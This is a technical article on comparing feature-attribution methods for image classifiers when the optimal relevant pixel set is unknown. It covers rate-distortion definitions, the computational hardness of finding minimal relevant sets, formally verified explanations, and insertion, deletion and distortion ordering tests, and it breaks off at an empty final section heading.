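# Comparing feature-attribution methods fairly when the optimal relevant set is unknown

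## Relevance maps, relevant sets and what a comparison needs

Feature-attribution methods explain single decisions of a machine-learning model. Given one input and one output of the model, they score each part of the input by how much it mattered to that output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small square patches, and the scores form a heatmap that can be laid over the picture.

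Dozens of feature-attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Anyone choosing a method therefore has to compare them, but can't score them against the correct explanation because nobody knows it for a trained image classifier.

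### The classifier's score and the relevance map

An image classifier computes one raw number, called a logit or pre-softmax score, for each class. Logits have no fixed scale. The last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these results over all classes. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, and people usually read them as probabilities.

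A class's softmax score can change while its logit stays the same. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives "dog" a logit of 4 and "wolf" a logit of 1. The softmax score for "dog" is then about 0.95. If a change to the picture raises the "wolf" logit to 4 and leaves the "dog" logit at 4, the softmax score for "dog" drops to 0.5. The phrase "the classifier's score" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which score is meant. A single paper may use both. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) states its theory for a score between 0 and 1 but computes its heatmaps from the pre-softmax score.

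A relevance map is the list of scores, one per pixel or patch, that an attribution method gives for one image and one classifier output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 scores at one per pixel. Some methods give only scores of zero or above, while others also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. Methods also use different scales. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, point out that a single value in a map often means little by itself and that the ranking of the pixels matters instead. This helps comparison because any two maps of the same image can be converted into rankings of the same pixels.

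A relevance map should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier responds to. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would point at. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, even though a map that highlights the hull would look more sensible. A box that an annotator has drawn around the boat therefore cannot serve as the correct answer. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to scoring attribution methods by their overlap with such boxes.

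### The main families of method

Gradient methods start from the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Plain saliency uses that derivative (or its size) directly, and SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients accumulates it along a straight line from a reference image, often all black, to the real one.

Backward-propagation methods send a quantity from the output back through the network, layer by layer, under special rules. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) redistributes the score so that each layer's total stays the same. Guided Backprop passes gradients back but suppresses the negative ones at each rectifying unit. Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM work at the last convolutional layer. They weight each feature map by its average gradient, sum the maps, keep the positive part and enlarge the coarse result to the size of the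 image.

Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the score changes. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records the drop in score at each position. RISE scores many randomly masked copies of the image and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of masked copies. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This value is the average change in the score when the feature joins those already present, taken over all orders of joining. Optimisation methods search for a map directly. The most important one here is rate-distortion explanation (RDE), which looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the score steady when all the others change.

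These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each variable. With the reference (1, 0), it assigns everything to x2, since x1 is the same in the reference and the input. Both attributions are correct for their reference, and neither establishes which variable "really" mattered. Comparing methods requires a target that doesn't depend on any one method's arithmetic.

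### Relevant sets, rate and distortion

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta illustrate such a target with an example. Alice and Bob share a classifier. Alice has a picture that it classifies as a monkey, and she may send Bob only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the classifier. Alice's best choice is to send the pixels that keep Bob's score close to hers.

In symbols, let x be the image, with d components, and Φ(x) its score. Choose a set S of components to keep and a probability distribution V that supplies replacements. Build a new image y that agrees with x on S and takes all its other components from a random draw from V. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues define the distortion of S as

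D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ],

the expected squared change in the score, halved. (The paper with the Alice and Bob story leaves out the ½, which doubles every value and alters no ranking.) The rate is the number of components in S, or their share of the total. A relevant set is one with low distortion at a stated tolerance, and the rate-distortion function records how small such a set can be:

R(ε) = the smallest size of any S with D(S) ≤ ε.

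Any set that reaches this minimum is an optimal relevant set. Keeping everything gives zero distortion, so R(ε) is at most d. R(ε) never increases as the tolerance ε grows. The names come from data compression, where there is a trade-off between the length of a message and the error in its reconstruction.

To turn this definition into a method, RDE replaces the yes-or-no choice for each pixel with a number between 0 and 1. It blends the pixel with its random replacement in that proportion and uses gradient descent to minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers. The penalty's weight indirectly determines how many pixels get high scores.

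The definition is simpler for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) calls S a δ-relevant set if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when S is fixed and the rest of the input is random. Because the outputs are 0 or 1, the squared change is also 0 or 1, so this condition is equivalent to D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

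The definition is still used, under various names. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, write τ for δ and illustrate it with an invented loan application. Guaranteeing the approval might require fixing six facts about the applicant. Fixing only income and debt-to-income ratio might leave a 2% chance that another applicant who matches on those two gets a different decision. A bank customer can understand two facts more easily than six, and the 2% measures the certainty lost by giving only two.

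Images provide a stronger reason to allow some error. Wäldchen and colleagues observe that a small manipulated patch can often change a classifier's output. If the output had to stay the same however the remaining pixels were filled in (δ = 1), the relevant set would have to cover much of the image, even if the object in it were small.

A relevant set is sufficient to preserve an output, whereas a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input. As Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the score may react strongly to a tiny change in one pixel even though the same information is present elsewhere in the image, and a pixel with a small gradient may still be needed to preserve the output. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a compact region that preserves a chosen output. They report that different network architectures often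 rely on different regions of the same image while preserving their outputs about equally well. A relevant set therefore depends on the classifier, output, replacement rule and tolerance as well as the photograph.

### An example small enough to solve

Wäldchen and colleagues use a function of three yes/no variables that a small neural network can compute exactly:

Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3).

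For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 because x1 and x2 are both 1. We replace each variable outside S with a fair coin flip. If S is empty, all eight inputs are equally likely. The four with x3 = 0 all give 1, and of the other four only (1, 1, 1) does, so the output stays 1 with probability 5/8. The same counting gives the probability for each of the other sets.

| Variables kept | Probability that the output stays 1 | Distortion D(S) |
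|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/16 |
| {1} or {2} | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| {3} | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 |

At δ = 0.6 the optimal relevant set is empty, because setting every variable by coin flip preserves the output often enough. At δ = 0.7 it has one member, and {1} and {2} are equally good. At δ = 0.9 it is {1, 2}. The optimal relevant set therefore depends on the tolerance δ and may not be unique.

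The replacement rule matters just as much. If zeros replace the coin flips, the fully replaced input is (0, 0, 0). The output there is already 1, so the optimal set is empty at every tolerance.

Keeping more variables can also lower the probability. Adding x3 to {1} lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2, because x3 = 1 rules out one of the two ways the output could be 1. A method that allows negative scores can express this. With the probabilities in the table as the set values, the Shapley values are 7/24 for x1, 7/24 for x2 and −5/24 for x3, which correctly ranks x1 and x2 on top. At a rate of one variable, a map that ranked x3 first would give a lower probability than keeping nothing.

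Several papers use a weaker condition than the "smallest" in the definition. *DD-CAM* (2026) looks for sets of internal units from which no single unit can be removed without changing the prediction, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) looks for sufficient pixel sets that contain no smaller sufficient set. A set can meet either condition and still be much larger than the smallest one. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3), again at (1, 1, 1) with δ = 1, the set {2, 3} guarantees the output and removing either feature loses that guarantee, but {1} guarantees the same output with only one feature.

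### If the optimal set were known

If we knew the optimal relevant set, comparing methods would be fairly simple. We could take as many top-ranked pixels from each map as the optimal set contains and count how many belong to it. In the three-variable example at δ = 0.9, a map that ranks x1 and x2 first scores two out of two, and a map that ranks x3 first scores one.

Even then, a fair comparison would have to accept any optimal set where several exist. At δ = 0.7, a map that picks x2 should not score lower than one that picks x1. The same issue arises with larger inputs. In another example from Wäldchen and colleagues, the function checks whether an eight-digit string contains three zeros in a row, and 01000010 contains two such runs, which share two positions.

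A harder problem is that sometimes no single ordering matches the optimal sets at all tolerances. Suppose a function of four binary variables outputs 1 if x1 = x2, or if x3 = 1 and x1 = x4. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and each variable that isn't kept is replaced by a fair coin flip. The best single variable to keep is x3, which preserves the output with probability 3/4, against 5/8 for each of the others. The best pair is {x1, x2}, which preserves it with certainty, while no other pair does better than 3/4. An ordering that is best at one variable must start with x3, so it cannot be best at two. Since a relevance map gives only one ordering, anyone comparing maps has to say how much each rate counts. One answer, from Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, is a variant of RDE that seeks the ordering with the lowest average distortion over all rates.

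For a real image classifier, the table of subsets has 2^d rows, and no known shortcut reliably finds the best subset. Without it, we cannot compare maps with the optimum directly. The usual substitute is an ordering test, which restores or removes pixels in the order a map gives and records the score at each step. This estimates the distortion each map achieves at each rate. It shows whether one map beat another under a particular replacement rule, but not how far either fell short of the optimum or whether the winner would still win under a different rule, so the choice of test needs its own justification before anyone relies on the ranking.

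## Why the optimal relevant set cannot be looked up or computed

For image classifiers of ordinary size, we can neither look up the optimal relevant set in an annotated dataset nor compute it from the classifier. If we could do either, ordering tests would be unnecessary. The two obstacles differ in strength, and the computational one is easy to overstate.

### Choices the definition leaves open

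The classifier and the image are given, but someone has to choose the replacement distribution V, the tolerance and how to measure a change in the score. Each of these choices can change the answer, as the three-variable example showed for the tolerance and the replacement rule.

Suppose sets A and B have the same number of pixels and the original score is 0.95. With A fixed, every random replacement of the other pixels lowers the score to 0.75. With B fixed, nine replacements in ten leave the score at 0.95 and one in ten lowers it to 0.05. A is better by half the mean squared change (0.02 against about 0.04 for B), but B is better by the mean absolute change (0.09 against 0.2 for A).

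Trained networks show the same dependence. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes sets of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantee a network's output as long as no other pixel changes by more than a chosen limit. For one handwritten 0, no pixels had to stay fixed at a limit of 1% of the brightness range, because no change within that limit altered the output. As the limit rose through 5% and 10% to 100%, more pixels had to stay fixed. *VeriX* leaves the limit to the user, and *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) calls the choice of δ "somewhat arbitrary".

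A photograph has no correct relevant set until someone has made all the choices. Once they are fixed, the smallest size is a definite number and at least one set attains it, so a benchmark could overcome this obstacle by publishing its conventions.

### What a person's outline misses

Many image datasets come with outlines of the objects, but these may not match the optimal relevant set, because a classifier may depend on something else, like the water around the boats in the earlier example.

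In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) constructed a case where the object in the image cannot be the relevant set. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, a common image network, each on photographs of two similar bird species. Before training, they kept or flipped each label with equal probability, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture in one of the new classes, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. No network could expect more than 50% accuracy without using this artefact, but 70% of them scored above 95% on test images. For these networks, an outline of the bird is the wrong relevant set if the artefact lies outside it.

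Zhou and colleagues planted the artefacts, so the 70% doesn't measure how often classifiers ignore the object in ordinary photographs. *VeriX* gives an example without them. For a handwritten 2, the set of pixels that guaranteed the output included black background as well as parts of the white strokes. Wu and colleagues explain that the network's output also depends on certain places being empty, since white pixels there could make the digit a 0 or a 3. On two kinds of traffic sign, the essential pixels lay in the white background around the dark symbols. A different sufficient set might still exist inside the strokes or the symbols, but an annotator's outline can't show whether one does.

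Knowing how a dataset was built may not reveal the optimal relevant set either. Adebayo and colleagues made a dog-versus-bird dataset in which the background perfectly matched the label, and took the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, and it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so the correlation in the data did not determine which region the model needed. Researchers can design data that avoid this ambiguity, but then the ground truth is known only for images and models built for the purpose.

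### Searching and estimating

Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to compute the optimal set. For functions with binary inputs and outputs, they asked whether a δ-relevant set with at most k members exists, given the function, an input and the number k. They proved that this question is NP^PP-complete for every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1.

NP contains the problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take very long. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PP contains the problems equivalent to deciding whether more than half of all random draws give "yes", however close the count is to half. NP^PP combines the two, with problems that involve guessing a candidate and then solving a PP problem to check it. A problem is NP^PP-complete if it belongs to this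 class and we can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time.

For relevant sets, the NP part comes from searching through subsets. The PP part comes from checking a single subset, which requires computing the probability that the output stays the same when the features outside the subset are random. The theorem excludes δ = 1 because one replacement that changes the output is then enough to reject the set, so the check no longer requires computing a probability.

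Computing the probability is the lesser problem in practice. It is hard only when the true value may be arbitrarily close to δ, and few users care whether a set preserves the output 90% or 89.99% of the time. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version with a gap, where a method only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall below δ − γ. Random sampling does this well. With γ = 0.1, their bound requires 220 samples for an error probability of at most one third, and the same formula gives 1,382 samples for at most one in a thousand. Each sample requires one run of the classifier, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

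The remaining option is to search for the optimal set. If we cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 square patches, there are 8,217,822,536 ways to keep ten of them. At 1,000 draws per set and 10,000 classifier runs per second, trying them all would take about 26 years for one image at one rate, though a full search is possible on coarser grids. The large number of sets doesn't by itself rule out a faster method. A list of 49 numbers has far more possible orderings, and a computer sorts it instantly. We need a theorem to show that no comparable method exists here.

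### Why approximation is hard too

Even finding a set close to the smallest possible size is hard. If the smallest δ-relevant set has k* members, an algorithm has approximation factor c if it always returns a size between k* and c · k*. Keeping all d components gives a factor of at most d. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. P = NP would mean that we could quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that the result holds even with the gap in probability.

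With d = 50,176 pixels and α = 0.1, the excluded factor is about 17,000. A guarantee with that factor would be almost worthless anyway, because if the smallest set had three pixels, an algorithm could meet it by returning the whole image. The number is only an illustration, since the theorem is asymptotic and does not establish a bound for any particular d.

The proof starts from satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of 0s and 1s to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Let the formula F have 10 variables and δ = 0.9. We build a larger function G around F.

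- Each variable of F becomes seven inputs of G. The variable counts as 1 only if all seven are 1.
- G has a separate block of 10,001 further inputs.
- G outputs 1 if F comes out true or if every input in the block is 1.

The input to be explained is all 1s, so the block makes the output 1 whatever F is. We choose which inputs to keep and replace the rest with coin flips. A variable is 1 if we keep all seven of its inputs, and 0 in 127 out of 128 cases if we randomize all seven. Choosing which inputs to keep therefore amounts to choosing an assignment for F.

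If some assignment makes F true, we keep the inputs of the variables it sets to 1. This takes at most 70 inputs, and the output stays 1 with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92. If no assignment makes F true, only the block can produce a 1. Keeping 10,000 inputs or fewer then leaves at least one coin flip in the block, so the output stays 1 with probability at most 1/2.

The smallest 0.9-relevant set thus has at most 70 members if F is satisfiable and more than 10,000 if it isn't. An algorithm with approximation factor 100 would return a set of at most 7,000 members in the first case and more than 10,000 in the second, so the size of the set would show whether F is satisfiable. A longer block widens the gap, and since its length may be any polynomial in the number of variables, the argument extends to the factor d^(1−α).

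Sampling easily distinguishes the probabilities in this construction, 0.92 and 0.5, so the difficulty lies entirely in the search. To capture both the search and the difficulty of comparing close probabilities, Wäldchen and colleagues use a different starting problem for the NP^PP theorem. It asks whether some assignment to the first few variables makes a formula true for most assignments to the rest.

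Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but efficient approximations exist in some cases. These approximations don't get around the theorem, because Shapley values divide credit among all the variables, whereas the problem here is to find a small set that preserves the output on its own.

### A good set without a certificate

Because of these results, Macdonald and colleagues proposed a heuristic, RDE. Its gradient descent stops where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the best point. RDE also estimates the distortion by treating the signals in each layer as normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

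Suppose such a method returns 3,000 pixels. We can estimate their distortion by sampling, and if the estimate is low enough, we have good evidence that the smallest relevant set has at most 3,000 pixels. To show that it has exactly 3,000, we would have to rule out every smaller set, which requires the original search.

Comparing methods can show that a relevant set is suboptimal, but it can't prove that a set is optimal. On STL-10, a collection of colour photographs, Macdonald and colleagues found that RDE's distortion fell fastest at low rates. At some rates, however, another method had lower distortion, so RDE's sets were not all optimal. Even at the rates where RDE had the lowest distortion, there may be better sets that none of the methods found.

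Even sufficiency is hard to guarantee. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that picks image segments meant to be almost enough to fix the output. They kept the chosen segments and filled in the rest from other images in the dataset. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, 85 of 100 explanations preserved the output across 10 such replacements, and 37 did so across 1,000. These failures can be consistent with the method's aim of near-sufficiency, since a set that preserves the output in 99.9% of independent draws still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. But a user who needs a guarantee can't get it from sampling.

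### What verified methods can compute

The hardness theorems describe the worst case among Boolean circuits, including functions like G that nobody uses to classify photographs. They also apply to neural networks because, as Macdonald and colleagues note, networks of fixed depth and moderate size can represent these circuits. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can work for all networks. A particular trained network may still be much easier, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. The theorems leave open whether a fast method exists for the networks people actually train.

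The best evidence on that question comes from formal verification, where software proves statements about every input in a region instead of sampling from it. *VeriX* starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the output could change if that pixel and all those already released varied within the chosen limit. *VeriX* releases the pixel only if the verifier proves that the output couldn't change. If the verifier always reaches an answer, one pass leaves a set of fixed pixels from which no single pixel can be dropped. Releasing more pixels only adds possible inputs, so a pixel that was needed early in the pass is still needed at the end.

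Wu and colleagues call the result "optimal", but they mean irreducible. They say that methods for finding the smallest set often take too much computation for large models and high-dimensional inputs. Their own experiment shows that an irreducible set can be much larger than the smallest one. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the sets averaged 180.6 pixels when *VeriX* visited the least sensitive pixels first and 294.2 when it visited pixels in random order, with the same network, images and limit. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that relying on a good order is circular, because choosing one requires knowing which pixels matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

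The guarantee in *VeriX* also differs from δ-relevance because it covers every permitted change, whereas δ-relevance allows some failures. But in the MNIST experiment, *VeriX* permitted changes of only 5% of the brightness range. An ordering test replaces pixels outright, so even the smallest set under the 5% limit could be far too small to preserve the output in that test.

Later work has mainly improved speed. The successor to *VeriX* (*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, 2024) releases pixels in batches found by binary search. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested this strategy on a network with 20 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which make a network non-linear. The strategy cut the average time per MNIST image from 183 to 65 seconds without changing the average size of the sets. It still aims for an irreducible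 set, as does *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025).

Irreducible sets are also infeasible to compute for larger networks. De Palma and colleagues put the feasible range at 20 to 60 ReLUs. They also tried a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained specifically for verified robustness, and allowed the verifier 60 seconds per check. To show that a pixel is needed, the verifier must find a counterfactual, a permitted change that alters the output once that pixel is free to vary. The standard procedure found no counterfactuals. They then proposed a "verifier-optimal" version, which lets the undecided pixels vary too during this search. The table gives their averages over three images from each dataset, including CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs.

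| Dataset and procedure | Features kept | With a counterfactual | Undecided | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, verifier-optimal | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, verifier-optimal | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 1.8 |

All these sets are proven sufficient within the chosen limit, but after seven hours on a CIFAR-10 image, the standard procedure had not shown that any of the kept features was necessary. The verifier-optimal version is faster and more informative, but its counterfactuals depend on changes to undecided pixels that belong to the kept set, so they don't show that the set is irreducible, let alone smallest. For comparison, VGG-16, which Macdonald and colleagues used for STL-10, has about 13.6 million ReLUs at an input size of 224 by 224, counted from its architecture.

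In *FAME*, Boumazouza and colleagues replace exact checks with bounds on the output that take less computation, so the method scales better. Two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but decisive together, so checking pixels separately can't justify releasing several at once. *FAME* therefore bounds the worst combined effect of a whole batch. This produced guaranteed sufficient sets for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where they report that exact methods are intractable. The sets can be larger, however, because a pixel stays whenever the bound is too loose to clear it. In the earlier *VeriX* experiments, switching from exact checks to bounds of this general kind raised the average MNIST set from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. *FAME* can shrink its sets afterwards with attacks and exact checks, but the target is again an irreducible set.

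Another approach is to restrict the model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that sum separate functions of single features. For these networks, the number of verifier checks falls from exponential to logarithmic in the number of features. An ordinary image classifier lacks this structure because it responds to combinations of pixels, and according to the paper, verification does "not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

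## Running an ordering test step by step

An ordering test avoids the search for the best set. At every rate, it uses the top-ranked pixels from each relevance map, so we only have to run the classifier on images that keep or lose those pixels. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this requires no annotated images.

### The procedure

We choose the images and the replacement rule in advance and use the same ones for every method. We then run the following steps for each image and each method.

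1. Pick the class whose score the test will follow. This is usually the class with the highest score on the original image, and it stays the same even if the altered images get a different prediction.
2. Compute the method's relevance map for that class.
3. Sort the components from the highest relevance score to the lowest. Put components with equal scores in random order.
4. Fix a list of counts from 0 to d, the total number of components, at which to run the classifier.
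5. Build an altered image at each count k. For insertion, keep the k top-ranked components and replace all the others. For deletion, replace the k top-ranked components and keep all the others.
6. Run the classifier on each altered image and record the score of the chosen class.
7. If the replacement rule is random, repeat steps 5 and 6 with new draws and average the results at each count.
8. Average over the images, plot the result against the share k/d, and add the curve of a random ordering as a control.
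9. If the comparison needs a single number, compute the area under the curve.

Ties in step 3 are common because many maps give a score of exactly zero to large parts of the image. A sorting routine that leaves ties in reading order would take those pixels row by row from the top, so the result would depend on where the object is. Ordering tied pixels at random avoids crediting the map for a ranking it didn't provide. Negative scores also need a convention. They come last if we sort by value, but the large ones come near the top if we sort by absolute value.

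In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues describe a common choice for step 4, which is to change N pixels at a time on an image of N by N pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then takes 224 steps and 225 classifier runs. But the curve can't show differences among the first 224 pixels, where a very short explanation would have its advantage. Other tests therefore start with small groups of pixels and enlarge them along the way.

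If only the area matters, fewer steps are enough. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, pick the counts at random and bound the error. For a score between 0 and 1, their bound requires 185 random counts to estimate the area for one image to within 0.1 of its full value with 95% probability, however many pixels the image has. Evenly spaced counts can be much more accurate. If the curve only rises, from 0 to 1, joining the points from 50 equal steps with straight lines gives an error of at most 0.01.

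The test takes little computing time compared with the search for an optimal set. Nine maps for each of 50 images, with 100 steps per map and 64 draws per step, require 2.88 million classifier runs. At the 10,000 runs per second assumed earlier, that takes about five minutes.

The random ordering in step 8 is necessary because a method can do worse than chance. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran deletion on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, and the score fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they followed Grad-CAM's ordering. This is partly because of how the classifier reacts to scattered replaced pixels, which depends on the replacement rule. The random ordering also helps check the code. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement rule, the random ordering's insertion and deletion curves should be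 mirror images, because removing k random components leaves a random set of d − k.

### The main versions and their formulas

For a given ordering, let y_k be the image in which we keep the first k components and replace the rest, and let z_k be the image in which we replace the first k and keep the rest. As before, Φ is the classifier's score for the chosen class.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) introduced a deletion test called region perturbation in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. It removes small regions instead of single pixels and fills them with random values. Its result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

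AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [Φ(x) − Φ(z_k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L and averaged over the images.

Here k counts regions and L is the number of regions removed. A higher AOPC is better because it means the score fell early. Since Φ(x) is the same in every term, AOPC equals the original score minus the average score along the deletion curve. If L covers the whole image, ranking methods from highest to lowest AOPC is therefore the same as ranking them from lowest to highest average score over the full curve. If L is smaller, only the first L regions in each ordering affect AOPC.

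Later papers usually call this kind of test pixel flipping, and the details vary. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) replaces single features with a placeholder value and reports the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills the gaps by inpainting, which extends the surrounding image into them.

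Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a pair of tests together with their attribution method, RISE. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels. Deletion starts from the original and sets pixels to zero. With m equal steps, the two areas are

Insertion = Σ w_j · Φ(y_kj) and Deletion = Σ w_j · Φ(z_kj), summed over j = 0, 1, …, m,

where kj is the count at step j. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the weights w_j as those of the trapezoid rule, which are 1/(2m) for the first and last steps and 1/m for the others. High insertion and low deletion are good. The first and last images are the same for every ordering, so only the steps in between can separate two methods.

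The version that Macdonald and colleagues proposed in 2019 starts from a completely random signal, restores the most relevant components first and records the distortion. With N random draws, the estimate at count k is

D_k = 1/N · Σ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y_k))², summed over the N draws of y_k.

Lower is better, and the plot of D_k against the rate approximates the rate-distortion function. This is an insertion test too, but it can rank methods differently from RISE's, even with the same replacement rule. One reason is that a restored image that scores higher than the original improves the insertion area but worsens the distortion. The other is that distortion includes the variation between draws. Suppose the original score is 1. One set gives 0.8 in every draw, and another gives 1 in four draws out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 0.8, so they get the same insertion score, but the distortion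 is 0.02 for the first and 0.1 for the second. To preserve this difference, we have to square the change in each draw before averaging.

Some tests record accuracy instead of a score, counting 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a network to produce the ordering, reports insertion, deletion and the difference between them. It also tracks accuracy while removing regions from the top and from the bottom of the ordering. Wang and Wang object to accuracy because a map explains the score of one class, whereas accuracy depends on all the classes.

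An ordering test should record the same output that the maps explain. Suppose a linear classifier has logits 3·x1 + 2·x2 for "dog" and 3·x1 + 1 for "cat", so the input (1, 1) gives 5 and 4. The feature x1 contributes more to the "dog" logit, so a correct map of that logit ranks it first. But setting x1 to zero lowers both logits by 3 and leaves the prediction unchanged, while setting x2 to zero changes the prediction to "cat". A deletion test that records accuracy would therefore give a better score to a map that ranks x2 first. A test that records the softmax score would have the same problem, because setting x1 to zero leaves the "dog" score at 0.73.

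### Why the ordering counts and the scores don't

Methods use different scales, so a test based on the scores themselves would need a conversion for each method. An ordering test avoids this by using only the order of the scores. If we double every score in a map, square a map of positive scores, or add a constant to every score, the ordering and the result stay the same.

Walker and colleagues regard the last of these as a fault. They added 5% or 10% of the maximum score to every pixel of a Guided Backprop map. The altered map assigns relevance to the entire background, but neither RISE's tests nor the others they examined can detect the change. They also compared two maps of a warplane, one from Guided Backprop and one from Left Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. The second map looks similar except for noise spread over the picture, yet it gets the higher insertion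 score.

Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), compares two curves. The model response, MR_k, is the classifier's score after k steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling. The density response, DR_k, is the share of the map's total magnitude that belongs to the first k components:

DR_k = (|a_1| + … + |a_k|) / (|a_1| + … + |a_d|),

where a_1 is the score of the component that ranks first. The insertion version of MAS is the average of MR_k minus the average gap |MR_k − DR_k|, apart from a final clipping and rescaling. For the warplane, the average model response was 0.992 for Left Integrated Gradients and 0.975 for Guided Backprop. The average gaps were 0.183 and 0.067, so the final scores were 0.809 and 0.908, and the ranking reversed.

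This makes sense if users will read the scores as shares of the output. But MAS assumes that a component's score should be proportional to the change it causes at its step in the test, and often no map can achieve that. One example is again f = x1 · x2 at (1, 1), with zeros as replacements. Restoring the first variable leaves the output at 0, and restoring the second raises it to 1. In any map, the top-ranked variable has at least half of the total magnitude, so the gap after one step is at least one half. Even the map that gives each variable one half, which seems the fairest answer, gets this penalty. MAS also disadvantages methods whose scores only express a ranking, as Møller and colleagues state theirs do.

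The warplane example is also weaker than it looks. Walker and colleagues prefer the Guided Backprop map because it is sharper, but sharpness is partly a matter of plausibility. The two insertion scores differ by only 0.017, which correctly indicates that both orderings work about equally well for someone who wants to know which pixels to keep.

### Every curve is an upper bound

The distortion version of the test has a direct connection to the optimal relevant set. Let P_k be the first k components of some ordering. This set has k members and distortion D(P_k), so the smallest set that meets the tolerance ε = D(P_k) has at most k members:

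R(D(P_k)) ≤ k.

In a plot of distortion against rate, every method's curve lies on or above the true rate-distortion curve, because no method can find a set with lower distortion than the optimal set at the same rate.

We can combine the curves by taking the lowest distortion any method reached at each rate. This lower envelope also lies on or above the true curve, and it is the best bound the comparison provides. Because R(ε) is the size of the smallest sufficient set, a set found at a low rate also bounds the distortion at higher rates, so we can keep the envelope from rising. Sets from other sources, such as a random search, can lower the envelope further.

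The envelope makes the comparison relative. If a method has a distortion of 0.05 at a rate of 5% and the envelope is at 0.02, the method is at least 0.03 above the optimum, but we don't know how much more.

The bound is tighter if we take the minimum distortion across methods for each image before averaging. Suppose one method has distortions of 0.02 and 0.10 on two images and another has 0.10 and 0.02. Both methods average 0.06, but choosing the better set for each image gives an average of 0.02.

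The curves are also estimates, so they can fall below the true curve by chance, and picking the lowest of several makes this more likely. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard error of the distortion for one image at one rate can be as large as 0.03 with 64 draws and 0.01 with 512. Measuring the chosen sets again with new draws removes the bias from picking the lowest.

### Insertion and deletion can disagree

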